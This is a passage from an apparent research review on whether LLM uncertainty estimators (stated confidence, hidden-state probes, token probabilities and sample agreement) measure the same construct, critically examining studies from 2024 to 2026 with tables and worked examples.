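The invented example below has one hard cell and one easy cell of equal size. Within each cell, all four combinations of the two calibrated scores are equally common, so the scores are independent.

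| Cell | Accuracy | Calibrated stated confidence | Calibrated probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.20 | 0.15 or 0.25 | 0.05 or 0.35 |
| Easy | 0.70 | 0.65 or 0.75 | 0.55 or 0.85 |

The rank correlation is 0 in each cell but 0.80 when the cells are pooled. A figure of 0.83 could therefore arise even if stated confidence and the probe were uncorrelated across the questions within each cell. The high figure is of little use for an honesty evaluation, which requires information about individual answers.

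The lower figure is also flawed. Ghosh and colleagues trained the probe to predict whether a question's semantic entropy was above the median within its cell. About half the questions in every cell therefore count as consistent, whether the model gets most of them right or almost none. As a result, raw probe scores can't reflect differences between cells well. If stated confidence does reflect them, pooling the cells will make the correlation lower than it is within cells.

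Noise alone probably doesn't hide a strong relationship. If we take the best agreement between formats, 0.247, as the reliability of stated confidence and assume 0.8 for the probe, correcting the correlation for unreliability gives $0.086/\sqrt{0.247\times0.8}$, or about 0.19. The figure is rough because the correction assumes random errors and stated confidence has systematic ones, but it is still far below what we would expect from two measures of the same thing.

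### The probe learned from the samples

The probe and the samples agreed moderately in most cells, which is the best agreement between different kinds of estimator in the audit. But the probe was trained to predict the semantic entropy of samples, so it isn't an independent measure of the model's confidence. A probe trained on correctness would have been a more independent test.

The agreement may not depend on the model's internal processing. Ghosh and colleagues trained a second classifier on the same labels, but gave it only the words of the question, weighted by rarity. They compared it with the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked, meaning its AUROC was at least 0.65 there and at the next depth tested. The probe did no better than the word-based classifier in 12 of 24 cells, including 9 of the 11 that tested factual recall. For the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned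 model on obscure facts, the probe scored 0.697 and the word-based classifier 0.788.

Words can work this well because some kinds of question have more predictable answers than others. A model may answer consistently when asked which country a city is in, for example, but give varied answers when asked for a minor politician's occupation. A classifier could learn to predict varied answers from the word "occupation" without access to the model.

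Later layers did add some predictive information. On factual recall, the probe's best AUROC averaged 0.88, compared with 0.81 for the word-based classifier. On mathematics, the averages were 0.79 and 0.64. These gaps somewhat overstate the probe's advantage, because each probe figure is the best of 21 depths and the 24 cells had to include at least one depth where the probe won. Still, the larger gap on mathematics suggests that the hidden states there contain information that is harder to get from the question itself.

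The registered hypothesis was that probes would start to work at earlier layers for recall than for reasoning. When tested at five depths, the gap was 13.6 percentage points of the model's depth. This passed the registered test, but a stricter permutation test gave a p-value of 0.052. Ghosh and colleagues then designed a finer analysis with 21 depths, in which probes started to work at an average depth of 7% for recall and 28% for reasoning. School word problems account for much of that difference. On the hardest mathematics problems, probes started to work almost as early as on recall.

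### Which estimator separates right answers from wrong ones?

On the 842 test questions with all three estimators, the probe's resolution and Brier score fell between those of the other two.

| Estimator | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

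A constant confidence of 28%, the models' overall accuracy, would have scored 0.202. Stated confidence improved on that by 15%, the probe by 25% and agreement among samples by 28%. Some of this improvement again comes from differences between cells, because an estimator that gave every answer its cell's accuracy would also beat a constant 28%.

The probe predicted correctness almost as well as sampling did, even though its training labels came from disagreement. This fits the idea that the two share a component. The weaker result for stated confidence doesn't rule out a single construct, since a noisy measure of the same construct would also have lower resolution.

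Ghosh and colleagues predicted that sampling would have the lowest ECE, followed by the probe and then stated confidence. The three values were almost the same on the full test set (0.043, 0.037 and 0.036), so this prediction also failed.

They also expected disagreements to fall into distinct types depending on features of the question. With a cutoff of 0.5, they counted 90 cases of "excessive hedging", where stated confidence was low but the other signals were high, and only 9 cases of the reverse, "performative certainty". Calibrated stated confidence almost never exceeded 0.5, so performative certainty could hardly ever appear, and the difference in counts is weak evidence of a tendency to understate confidence. All 90 hedging cases came from two cells, and the other 9 came from one.

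Stated confidence minus the sampling score averaged −0.006, with a standard deviation of 0.114. The average is close to zero partly because both scores had been calibrated to the same accuracy, so it isn't evidence that they agree. The size of the difference was unrelated to the question's length or to whether it contained dates, numbers or several names. Counting cases above and below 0.5 would have shown a pattern that came mostly from the cutoff.

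Of the five registered hypotheses, two were falsified, one was unsupported, one had partial support, and one went untested because the base model's stated confidence was unusable. Each cell had 500 questions instead of the registered target of 2,000, and only 100 of them were test questions. Human checkers agreed with the automatic grading on 195 of 200 answers, but all five errors were correct mathematics answers marked wrong. The audit did not measure token probability, one of the main estimators.

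### Stated confidence against token probability

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks, with up to a few hundred questions each. It correlated the confidence score a model stated, from 0 to 10, with the rescaled probability of the option it chose. The average correlation within a task was 0.135. With 200 questions, a correlation has to exceed about 0.14 to be distinguishable from zero, so a typical result was borderline.

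Averaging made the agreement look stronger, as it did in the audit. When Zhang and colleagues averaged each score separately for every combination of model, task and prompt, the averages correlated at 0.48. Much of that correlation arose because instruction-tuned models had higher averages on both measures than base models. The correlation was 0.26 among base models and about zero among instruction-tuned ones.

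The correlations also depend on how widely the stated scores are spread. The average correlation was 0.34 for Qwen2.5 models and 0.22 for Qwen3 models. The standard deviation of the stated scores was 1.23 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and 0.71 for the Qwen3 base model of the same size. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a *lossy channel*. If a model gives a 9 whether its token probability is 0.6 or 0.95, the stated score doesn't reflect the difference. The correlation could therefore be low even if there is a single underlying quantity, because the stated score measures it poorly.

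Agreement also depends on prompt wording. In three base models, telling the models that their previous work was excellent raised their average stated score from 8.43 to 8.81 and reduced the correlation between stated scores and token probability from 0.27 to 0.13. Even an irrelevant remark reduced the correlation to 0.18.

Another, more basic reason for the weak relationship may be that the model doesn't derive its stated confidence from the answer's token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that altering the hidden state that produces the first answer token had no detectable effect on stated confidence. By contrast, *Oops, Wait* (2026) found strong positive correlations between self-reported confidence and token probabilities in reasoning models. But it used the probabilities of words associated with correct reasoning minus those of words associated with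 incorrect reasoning, rather than the probability of an answer.

### Does entropy behave differently from token probability?

Zhang and colleagues also compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, computed from five samples per question and sign-reversed so that higher values mean more agreement among the samples. Across ten instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models, the correlation averaged 0.40 on trivia questions, ranging from 0.15 to 0.59, and 0.08 on questions about a passage. For the corresponding base models, it averaged 0.19 on trivia questions and −0.03 on passage questions.

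The trivia result is the best evidence here that stated confidence and sampling can agree. The low figures for passages are harder to interpret because the prompts included example answers with randomly chosen confidence scores. A correct answer could appear with a confidence of 0, which may have led the model to treat the scores as arbitrary.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the eight classification tasks with two prompts each, for 16 settings in total. Stated confidence correlated positively with token probability in 15 settings, and the average correlation across all 16 was 0.35. It correlated negatively with reversed entropy in 11 settings, with an overall average of −0.11. They conclude that token probability and entropy capture different internal views of reliability.

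That conclusion doesn't follow, because the entropy in this test came from the same option probabilities and not from samples. With two options, it is

$$H=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

which depends only on $p$, the probability of the chosen option. If the model chooses the more probable option, a higher $p$ always means a lower $H$. The two measures must then put the questions in exactly the same order. Yet on a two-option task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlations with stated confidence under the first prompt were 0.58 for token probability and −0.36 for reversed entropy. Pearson correlations can change when one variable is stretched or compressed, but a reversal this large needs another explanation.

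The reversal probably arose because the researchers averaged stated confidence in only one of the two comparisons. For token probability, they used the model's stated confidence in the answer it chose. For entropy, they asked for its confidence in every option separately and took the average. If a model's confidences in two competing options added up to 1, that average would be 0.5 on every question, however sure the model was. The reversal is therefore probably weak evidence about whether entropy and token probability measure different things.

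### Do estimators cluster by method or by target?

Agnimo and colleagues looked for groups among the estimators themselves. Out of their 46 estimators and a baseline that only counts tokens, they took the seven scores with the highest average AUROC and correlated them with one another. The scores formed three clusters:

- **Token probabilities.** This cluster contains sequence probability and three scores derived from it. One discounts alternative tokens that would not change the meaning, another adjusts for how far the answer differs from sampled ones, and the last, SentenceSAR, combines the probabilities of several samples with their similarity.
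- **Length.** The number of tokens in the answer correlated at 0.61 with AttentionScore, which adds up contributions from the model's attention weights token by token.
- **Contradiction among samples.** A score called Eccentricity measures how widely the samples spread when a second model judges which of them contradict each other. It correlated only weakly with all the others.

Within the first cluster, sequence probability and the two scores that adjust it correlated at 0.78 or more. Much of this agreement was to be expected, because all three methods start from the probability of the same answer, though Agnimo and colleagues find it informative because the methods are built differently.

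The estimators cluster more by what they take as input than by what they are meant to measure. SentenceSAR and Eccentricity both assess uncertainty from a set of samples, but SentenceSAR clusters with sequence probability, which scores one answer. SentenceSAR and sequence probability both use token probabilities, while Eccentricity does not. Campbell and Fiske would call this method variance, although correlations among seven scores can't rule out that the clusters also reflect different aspects of uncertainty.

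How well the scores work also depends on the task. When the task was to stay faithful to a supplied text, AttentionScore had an average AUROC of 0.69 and Eccentricity had 0.40, which is worse than chance. On short factual questions, AttentionScore had 0.59 and Eccentricity had 0.74. If both measured one quantity with a constant amount of noise, the same estimator should do better on both tasks. Answer length explains some of the reversal. Llama 2 13B made unsupported statements in 27% of its shortest answers to the faithfulness task and 85% of its longest, so a score that rises with length would do well on that task even if it didn't measure confidence.

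The seven scores were also selected. P(True) didn't qualify because its average AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.51 on the four datasets. The study included no probe trained on correctness and no confidence stated as a number, so it doesn't show how those relate to the rest.

### Agreement within sampling

In *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) had 14 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, grade students' answers. Each model graded every answer five times. The researchers calculated 14 uncertainty scores from those five gradings, some from the grades alone and others from the similarity of the written explanations.

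The scores generally correlated above 0.5, and the pattern was similar across models, questions and prompts. Scores based on the grades correlated strongly with one another, as did scores that used the same measure of similarity between explanations. But all the scores summarize the same samples, so the correlations don't show whether sampling agrees with any other method.

High correlations among the grade-based scores are almost unavoidable, because five gradings can split in only seven ways, from all the same to all different. The scores can still disagree, as two of these splits show:

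| Score | Split of 3, 1 and 1 | Split of 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority share | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Number of different grades | 3 | 2 |
| Entropy | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Lead of the top grade over the next | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The model is less certain in the first case when measured by entropy, but less certain in the second when measured by the lead of the top grade. The majority share is the same in both. None of these scores is wrong, so there is no single measure of how far a given set of samples agrees.

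### Probes trained on correctness

An earlier comparison, by Mahaut and colleagues in 2024, did include such probes. They applied five kinds of estimator to eight Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 47 billion parameters. They asked how well the methods' estimates align, but measured how accurately each method predicted the truth. For judging whether a statement was true, the trained probe beat sequence probability by about 0.3 on average in area under the precision-recall curve, where chance equals the share of positive cases and a perfect score is 1. For predicting whether a model would answer a question correctly, most of the untrained methods were close to chance.

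The comparison favoured the probe, since only the probe had learned from labelled examples. The question-answering test also defined sequence probability unusually, as the average log-probability of the tokens in the *question*. This measured how surprising the question was rather than how likely the answer was.

Mahaut and colleagues report correlations only between the probe's own scores in different languages. Its scores for English statements and their French translations correlated at 0.65 to 0.92, depending on the model, and at 0.35 to 0.87 for Polish. These correlations are evidence that the probe is reliable, and quite good evidence for the larger models, but they don't measure whether it agrees with other estimators.

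More recent work also compares the estimators' accuracy without measuring how closely they agree. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, in models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, probes reached AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was near chance. Such differences in accuracy place only a loose limit on agreement. If one score correlated at 0.5 with correctness and another at 0, the correlation between the two scores could be as high as 0.87. To measure agreement, researchers have to compute the correlation between the estimators directly.

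### Which pairs converge?

Campbell and Fiske asked for correlations that are clearly above zero and large enough to encourage further work, but they set no minimum value. The table applies that standard to all six pairs of estimators.

| Pair | Evidence | Does it meet the criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence and probe | 0.086 across Qwen2.5 models | No |
| Stated confidence and token probability | 0.135 on average across 30 models, 0.34 for Qwen2.5 | Not on average |
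| Stated confidence and sampling | Near zero in the audit; 0.40 on trivia and 0.08 on passages in instruction-tuned models | On trivia only |
| Probe and sampling | Moderate in most cells of the audit | Yes, but the probe learned from samples |
| Token probability and sampling | Strong when the scores share an input, weak for Eccentricity | Not independently |
| Probe and token probability | No correlation in any of these studies | Not tested |

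No pair of estimators therefore passes in a way that is both general and independent of how researchers built them. Stated confidence does fail in the models tested, although its narrow range and sensitivity to the prompt could explain much of the failure. The 0.40 on trivia suggests that stated confidence can track the same thing as sampling when the questions are simple and the scores vary enough.

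For short answers, token probability and sampling must mathematically agree to some extent. The weak correlation with Eccentricity more likely reflects length, wording and the choice of clustering method than two separate states of the model. P(True) would be a better test because it doesn't have to match the samples. Chen and colleagues found a 15% overlap between the questions rated most uncertain by P(True) and those rated most uncertain by semantic entropy. If both scores were normally distributed, that overlap would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.15.

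The missing comparison between probes and token probability would be easy to make. A researcher can record the hidden states and the token probabilities in the same run of an open-weight model, train the probe on correctness, and correlate the two scores on held-out questions, separately for each model and task. Adding P(True) and ten samples per question would cover most of the table with one dataset.

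## Do the estimators reflect the model, or only how hard the question looks?

Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of France and then for the occupation of a minor nineteenth-century politician. On the second question, the model's token probabilities will probably be lower, its samples will agree less and its stated confidence may drop. The estimators would then agree with one another, but anyone could have predicted this pattern from the questions alone. The estimators might therefore agree because they all reflect how hard the question looks, not the model's confidence.

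It is hard to tell whether an estimator reflects the model's knowledge or the question's apparent difficulty, because the two are usually correlated. A rare name makes a question look hard and also makes the model less likely to have learned the answer in training. The two diverge when a model knows an obscure fact or doesn't know a famous one. An honesty evaluation depends on such cases because it has to establish what a particular model believed, rather than what a typical model knows.

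| Test | Expected result if an estimator reflects only apparent difficulty | Expected result if it reflects the model's own state |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's errors from the question text | The text works as well as the estimator | The estimator works better |
| Use one model's confidence to predict another model's errors | It works equally well for both models | It works better for the model it came from |
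| Apply the estimator to new subjects or formats | Performance drops, because the cues have changed | Performance mostly holds |

Transfer to new subjects is the weakest of these tests, because a model might represent its confidence differently on different subjects. A probe could then fail on a new subject even if it had measured confidence on the old one.

### Predicting errors from the question text

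In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tried to predict, without using Llama 3 8B, which questions it would get right. They passed each question through a sentence encoder, a small model that turns text into a list of numbers, and trained a classifier on the result. The encoder has 22.7 million parameters, so it can't store many facts. The classifier still reached AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.

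Part of the explanation is how the datasets are built. Yes/no questions are easier to guess, and a model may know more about one subject than another. Some answer keys are also incomplete. For instance, Daniel Bernoulli worked in several fields, but one key lists only physics. A classifier can therefore learn that answers to this kind of question are often marked wrong. Seo and colleagues removed some of these shortcuts by dropping yes/no questions or using different subjects for training and testing.

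| Dataset | Question text | Hidden-state probe | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.692 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.731 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.721 |
| Mintaka, new subjects and no yes/no questions | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.755 |

The probe predicted better than a small encoder that read only the question text in every row, so it probably captured something about Llama. The encoder may also have missed features of the question that a larger model detects. But much of the probe's original score came from shortcuts, and once those were removed, token probability, measured after an instruction to answer in one word, did better than the probe. A few probabilities can't encode much about a question's subject, which may be why removing the shortcuts affected them less.

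Other studies of small models found a smaller performance difference between probes and question features. In the audit by Ghosh and colleagues, a word-based classifier usually matched the probe on factual recall. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, hidden states predicted correct answers at most 3 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline built from prompt features, which is within the noise. On obscure items, they were 2.5 points less accurate.

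The evidence for a signal specific to the model is better in mathematics. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results, which let them compare what students found hard with how often a model succeeded. To predict each of these two measures, they trained one linear probe on the model's hidden state before the answer and a second predictor on the words of the problem. The table gives the rank correlations between the predictions and the true values.

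| Model | Student difficulty: probe | Student difficulty: words | Model success: probe | Model success: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The hidden states predicted how hard problems were for students much better than how hard they were for the model. Some of this difference is noise, because Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated GPT-OSS's success rate from only five answers per problem. But the difference was still large for Qwen, for which they used fifty answers per problem.

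The probes for model success predicted GPT-OSS's failures better than the student ratings did at all three reasoning levels, so they weren't measuring only student difficulty. The correlation between the probe's predictions and the student ratings also fell from about 0.65 to 0.45 as the model reasoned more. But on programming tasks, the words of the problem were almost as informative as the hidden state, and for one model slightly more so (0.83 against 0.81).

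### Predicting another model's errors

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states or those of another model reading the same question. They used Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, all from 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the full test sets, a model's own states had no consistent advantage over another model's.

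This result is hard to interpret because two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. If a probe can predict from Llama's states whether Llama will succeed, its predictions will usually be right for Qwen too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the trained probes but tested them only on questions where exactly one of the two models was right. On factual questions, a model's own states then predicted its success better than the other model's states did in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but on mathematical questions they had no advantage.

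The factual advantage was small. Averaged over layers, it was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC for the three original models, in a version of the analysis that also included a 32-billion-parameter model. The published figures imply that the probes on a model's own states had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. Even at the best layer, they reached about 0.53 to 0.59.

The test also puts the other model's hidden states at a disadvantage. If they carry information about that model's own success, this information would push the probe toward incorrect predictions, because whenever one model is right the other is wrong. This may explain part of the gap. It would still be evidence that hidden states contain model-specific information, but for the other model.

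*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that, without extra training, models of up to 72 billion parameters were not systematically better at judging whether their own answers were correct than at judging another model's answers.

### Yes/no judgements from 20 models

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (May 2026), Moran and Whiting applied this kind of test to stated confidence on a larger scale. They asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question, and recorded one yes or no at temperature 0. The questions came from six benchmarks, with 421 to 1,000 questions each: SQuAD with the source passages removed (factual recall), MMLU-Pro (many subjects), LegalBench (law), MATH and OmniMath (mathematics), and SciCode (scientific programming). The study covers only stated judgements, so it is not direct evidence about probes or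 token probabilities.

Some models answer yes much more readily than others, which makes ordinary correlations misleading. Suppose model A answers yes to 80 of 100 questions and model B to 20, all of them among A's 80. The two might rank the questions identically and differ only in the confidence required for a yes, but the ordinary correlation between their answers is 0.25. *Tetrachoric correlation* assumes that each answer depends on a continuous, normally distributed signal, and that a model answers yes when the signal passes that model's own threshold. It estimates the correlation between the signals, which is 1 in this example.

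Moran and Whiting then looked for common factors in these correlations, as psychologists do with factor models. On SQuAD, one factor accounted for about 55% of the variance across models. One factor was less dominant on MMLU-Pro and LegalBench, where they counted three or four effective factors. They interpret the main factor as a shared scale of difficulty, on which models differ mostly in their thresholds.

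A factor shared across the models' judgements doesn't prove that they depend only on how a question looks. One factor also accounted for about 68% of the variance in the models' actual performance on SQuAD, so the models largely get the same questions right. Each model's judgements could in principle depend on whether it can answer the question and still match the others'.

Moran and Whiting compared the models in pairs to test for knowledge specific to one model. If model A is more confident than model B that it can answer a question, A should be more likely to get it right. They used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure the rank correlation between differences in the models' confidence and differences in their performance. The correlation averaged only 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on OmniMath and 0.072 on MATH.

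Even these small values may not reflect self-knowledge. If one model always says yes and is usually right, and another always says no and is usually wrong, the more confident model would usually be the better one, although neither model's confidence varies from question to question. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

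They also shuffled the questions separately for each model, while keeping each judgement with its outcome. This preserves how well each model's confidence predicts its own performance but removes whatever the models have in common. Except on MATH, the average $\tau$ was clearly higher in the shuffled data than in the real data, so differences in confidence between models would have been more informative if the models' self-assessments had been independent of one another.

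On MATH, the effect came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason at length. The median $\tau$ in these pairs was 0.129, while pairs in which both models or neither had this training showed no significant effect. Moran and Whiting found that the reasoning models often solved the problem before predicting whether they could. They don't count this as self-knowledge, which they define as assessing an ability without using it. That seems fair for their question, but confidence does have some basis when the model has just worked out the answer.

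The factor analysis also had problems on the reasoning benchmarks. If signals A and B correlate at 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must correlate at 0.62 or more. On SciCode and OmniMath, the estimated correlations violated constraints like this, which Moran and Whiting take as a sign that the signals aren't normally distributed. They treat the factor results for these benchmarks and MATH as exploratory. The pairwise comparison doesn't assume normality.

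A further test compared one representative model's share of yes answers, when asked the same confidence question 20 times, with the average judgement of all the models. The group average predicted the model's errors better in six of seven cases and about equally well in the other. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.750 for the group average and 0.622 for the model's own answers. The comparison somewhat favours the group, because averaging over different models cancels some of their individual errors, which averaging repeated answers from one model can't do.

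Simple features of the question text did better than Gemini Flash's own judgements on LegalBench (0.662 against 0.474). But on SQuAD they were at chance for GPT-4o, whose own judgements reached 0.731. GPT-4o must have used more than these features, though other models may have had the same information. A yes or no is also a coarse measure of confidence, so finer ratings might reveal a weak individual signal that the pairwise test missed.

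### Moving a probe to new questions

In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 19 kinds of input from five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, one of them from 2026. The inputs included hidden states, attention patterns, token probabilities and summaries of these. On questions from the training dataset, simple linear probes on hidden states or attention were hard to beat, and they reached most of their performance with 128 to 256 labelled examples.

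These probes lost much of their advantage on other datasets, especially when the format changed, for example from short answers to multiple choice. Probes given a more compact input, either the ten highest token probabilities or a measure of how widely the internal states spread out, transferred better. More complex classifiers generally transferred worse than linear ones. We would expect this if a probe with access to the full hidden state learns which subjects and formats are easy, as in the experiments of Seo and colleagues.

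Prompts and labels also change what a probe learns. On multiple-choice questions, asking for a short explanation before the answer usually made the probes less accurate than asking for no reasoning or long reasoning, although the models' answers didn't get worse. Srey and colleagues also compared three automatic ways of labeling the training answers, and found that labels from a language model produced better probes than labels based on word overlap with a reference answer.

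*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows the risk of using word overlap to label answers. When small models wrote conclusions to logic problems, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted keyword-based labels about as well as hidden states did (0.870 against 0.856). Such labels partly measure what an answer looks like, so a probe can predict them without detecting whether the model knows the answer. When predictions were made before the model answered, four measures of the problem's difficulty beat every probe on new problems.

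Srey and colleagues also applied probes trained on short questions to individual claims in longer texts about people, cities, films and other topics. The better probes were competitive with sampling on average, but some were close to chance on particular topics. Results from passing the text through a different model suggested that a probe doesn't need the internal states of the model that wrote it. Such a probe could be useful for checking facts, but it can't measure the writing model's own confidence.

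### Hidden knowledge

If hidden states contained only apparent difficulty, they shouldn't help to choose between several answers to one question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found that they do help. They define a model's knowledge relative to a scoring method $S$, as the share of pairs in which a right answer scores higher than a wrong one:

$$K_q=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

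Here $\Omega$ contains every pair of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$ to the question $q$. A model has *hidden knowledge* if a score based on its internal states gives a higher average $K$ than any score based on its token probabilities. Because $K$ compares answers to the same question, differences in difficulty between questions can't raise it.

One question asks which company made the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2's candidate answers included two right and four wrong, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Sequence probability ranked three of the pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five, and a linear probe ranked all eight.

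Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, sampling 1,000 answers per question. The probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best token-probability score (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) similarly reports that a linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics.

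In both studies, the method that used hidden states was trained on labelled examples, while the outputs were not adjusted with any. Villuri and colleagues show that a small correction to the output can greatly improve accuracy. They asked Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered yes every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, but the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" already reached 0.887, so the output carried much of the same information. The model always answered yes because its score for "yes" was higher even for the conclusions it rated least likely to follow. Moving the threshold raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a version with 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the output's.

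Some of the probe's signal also came from how plausible the conclusion looked. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, which are needed to judge whether a conclusion follows, the probe still reached 0.817. On invalid conclusions that swapped the roles of the people or things involved, the probe dropped to 0.592 without the premises but reached 0.915 with them, so the model had to some extent checked whether the conclusion followed.

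A badly placed threshold can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, since adding the same amount to every score leaves $K$ unchanged. Part of their gap more likely comes from the probe's training. Ties could also contribute, because they count as failures. For example, P(True) gave 0.980 to both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group".

The choice of output score also matters when a model picks from a list of options. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) computed the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers from fifty labelled examples, and used this direction to score new answers. With a small Gemma model, this method picked the right answer to 66.5% of science questions, compared with 44.4% when options were ranked by the probability of their text. Text probability is a weak baseline because it depends on the length and wording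 of the options, and the model might have done better if asked to choose a letter. The lead was larger on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, at 38 to 52 percentage points across five models, but a direction fitted to that dataset might reflect how its true answers tend to be worded. A direction fitted to the science questions did not work on TruthfulQA, so the method did not find one general signal of correctness.

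Studies that combine hidden states with output information suggest that hidden states add something, but often not much. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that they raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.060 over output information alone, in two models on two tasks. On one of these tasks, knowing only which item the question was about gave an AUROC of 0.98. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. Probes and token probabilities therefore seem to overlap considerably, and the probe signal that remained varied with the model's architecture and training.

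The remainder needn't be knowledge of the truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) finds that when a model gives a wrong answer because of a strong association, its internal processing is nearly the same as when it recalls a fact correctly. "Sydney" as the capital of Australia could be one of these wrong answers. A probe that can't distinguish the two cases is a poor error detector, but it might still measure confidence well.

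## Do stated confidence and token probability track different things?

Most of the studies so far compare estimators with one another or with the correctness of answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) also compares them with what the model later does with its answer. Stated confidence predicts that behaviour much better than it predicts correctness, while token probability predicts both about equally well. This difference is the strongest evidence so far that the two estimators measure more than one construct.

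### Answer, rate, then commit or abstain

Kumaran asked each model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer. In a separate call, Kumaran showed the model the question and its answer and asked it to rate how likely the answer was to be right, using one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and also a number from 0 to 100. In another call, the model received the question and answer and had to either commit, which meant showing the answer to a fictitious user, or abstain. The rating prompt didn't mention this choice. Token probability was the probability of the chosen option, rescaled with a temperature fitted on other questions.

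The main experiment used Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, all answering without written reasoning. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions given here with four options, and from the science and engineering part of MMLU-Pro, with ten options. Each of the eight model-dataset pairs had 500 to 2,000 questions.

For each estimator, Kumaran calculated one AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones and another for separating commitments from abstentions. The *decision–truth gap* is the AUROC for the decision minus the AUROC for correctness.

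| Estimator | AUROC for correctness | Median gap | Range of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.13 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| Stated confidence, number | 0.51 to 0.68 | +0.20 | −0.05 to +0.25 |
| Token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | +0.018 | −0.06 to +0.14 |

The gap figures in the second row leave out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, where over 98% of the numbers were 100. The clearest case is Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, where its labels barely separated right answers from wrong ones (0.53) but predicted its later decisions well (0.80). Token probability also had gaps of 0.14 for Gemma 3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o on SimpleQA, so the contrast between the estimators isn't uniform.

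The decision prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Without this warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the median gaps hardly changed (0.16 for labels and 0.01 for token probability).

Kumaran also put all three scores into one regression and split up the explained variance, using a substitute measure of fit for yes/no outcomes. For correctness, token probability alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the total, while the stated scores each added little (a median of 2%). For the decision, the scores shared a median of 45% of the total. The more informative stated score added 34% of its own, and token probability added 11%.

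The large shared part and the direct correlations both suggest that the estimators have something in common. Labels and token probability had rank correlations of 0.17 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.135 that Zhang and colleagues found. For Qwen 3 on SimpleQA, the stated number correlated more with token probability (0.51) than with the stated label (0.36). If stated confidence were a separate construct, discriminant validity would require the number to correlate more with the label than with token probability.

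### Can a threshold explain the gap?

A single confidence signal can predict a model's decisions better than it predicts correctness if the model decides by comparing that signal with a threshold. Suppose a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model commits to an answer whenever its confidence exceeds 0.5. Confidence then predicts the decision with an AUROC of 1 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.83, because some high-confidence answers are wrong and some low-confidence answers are right.

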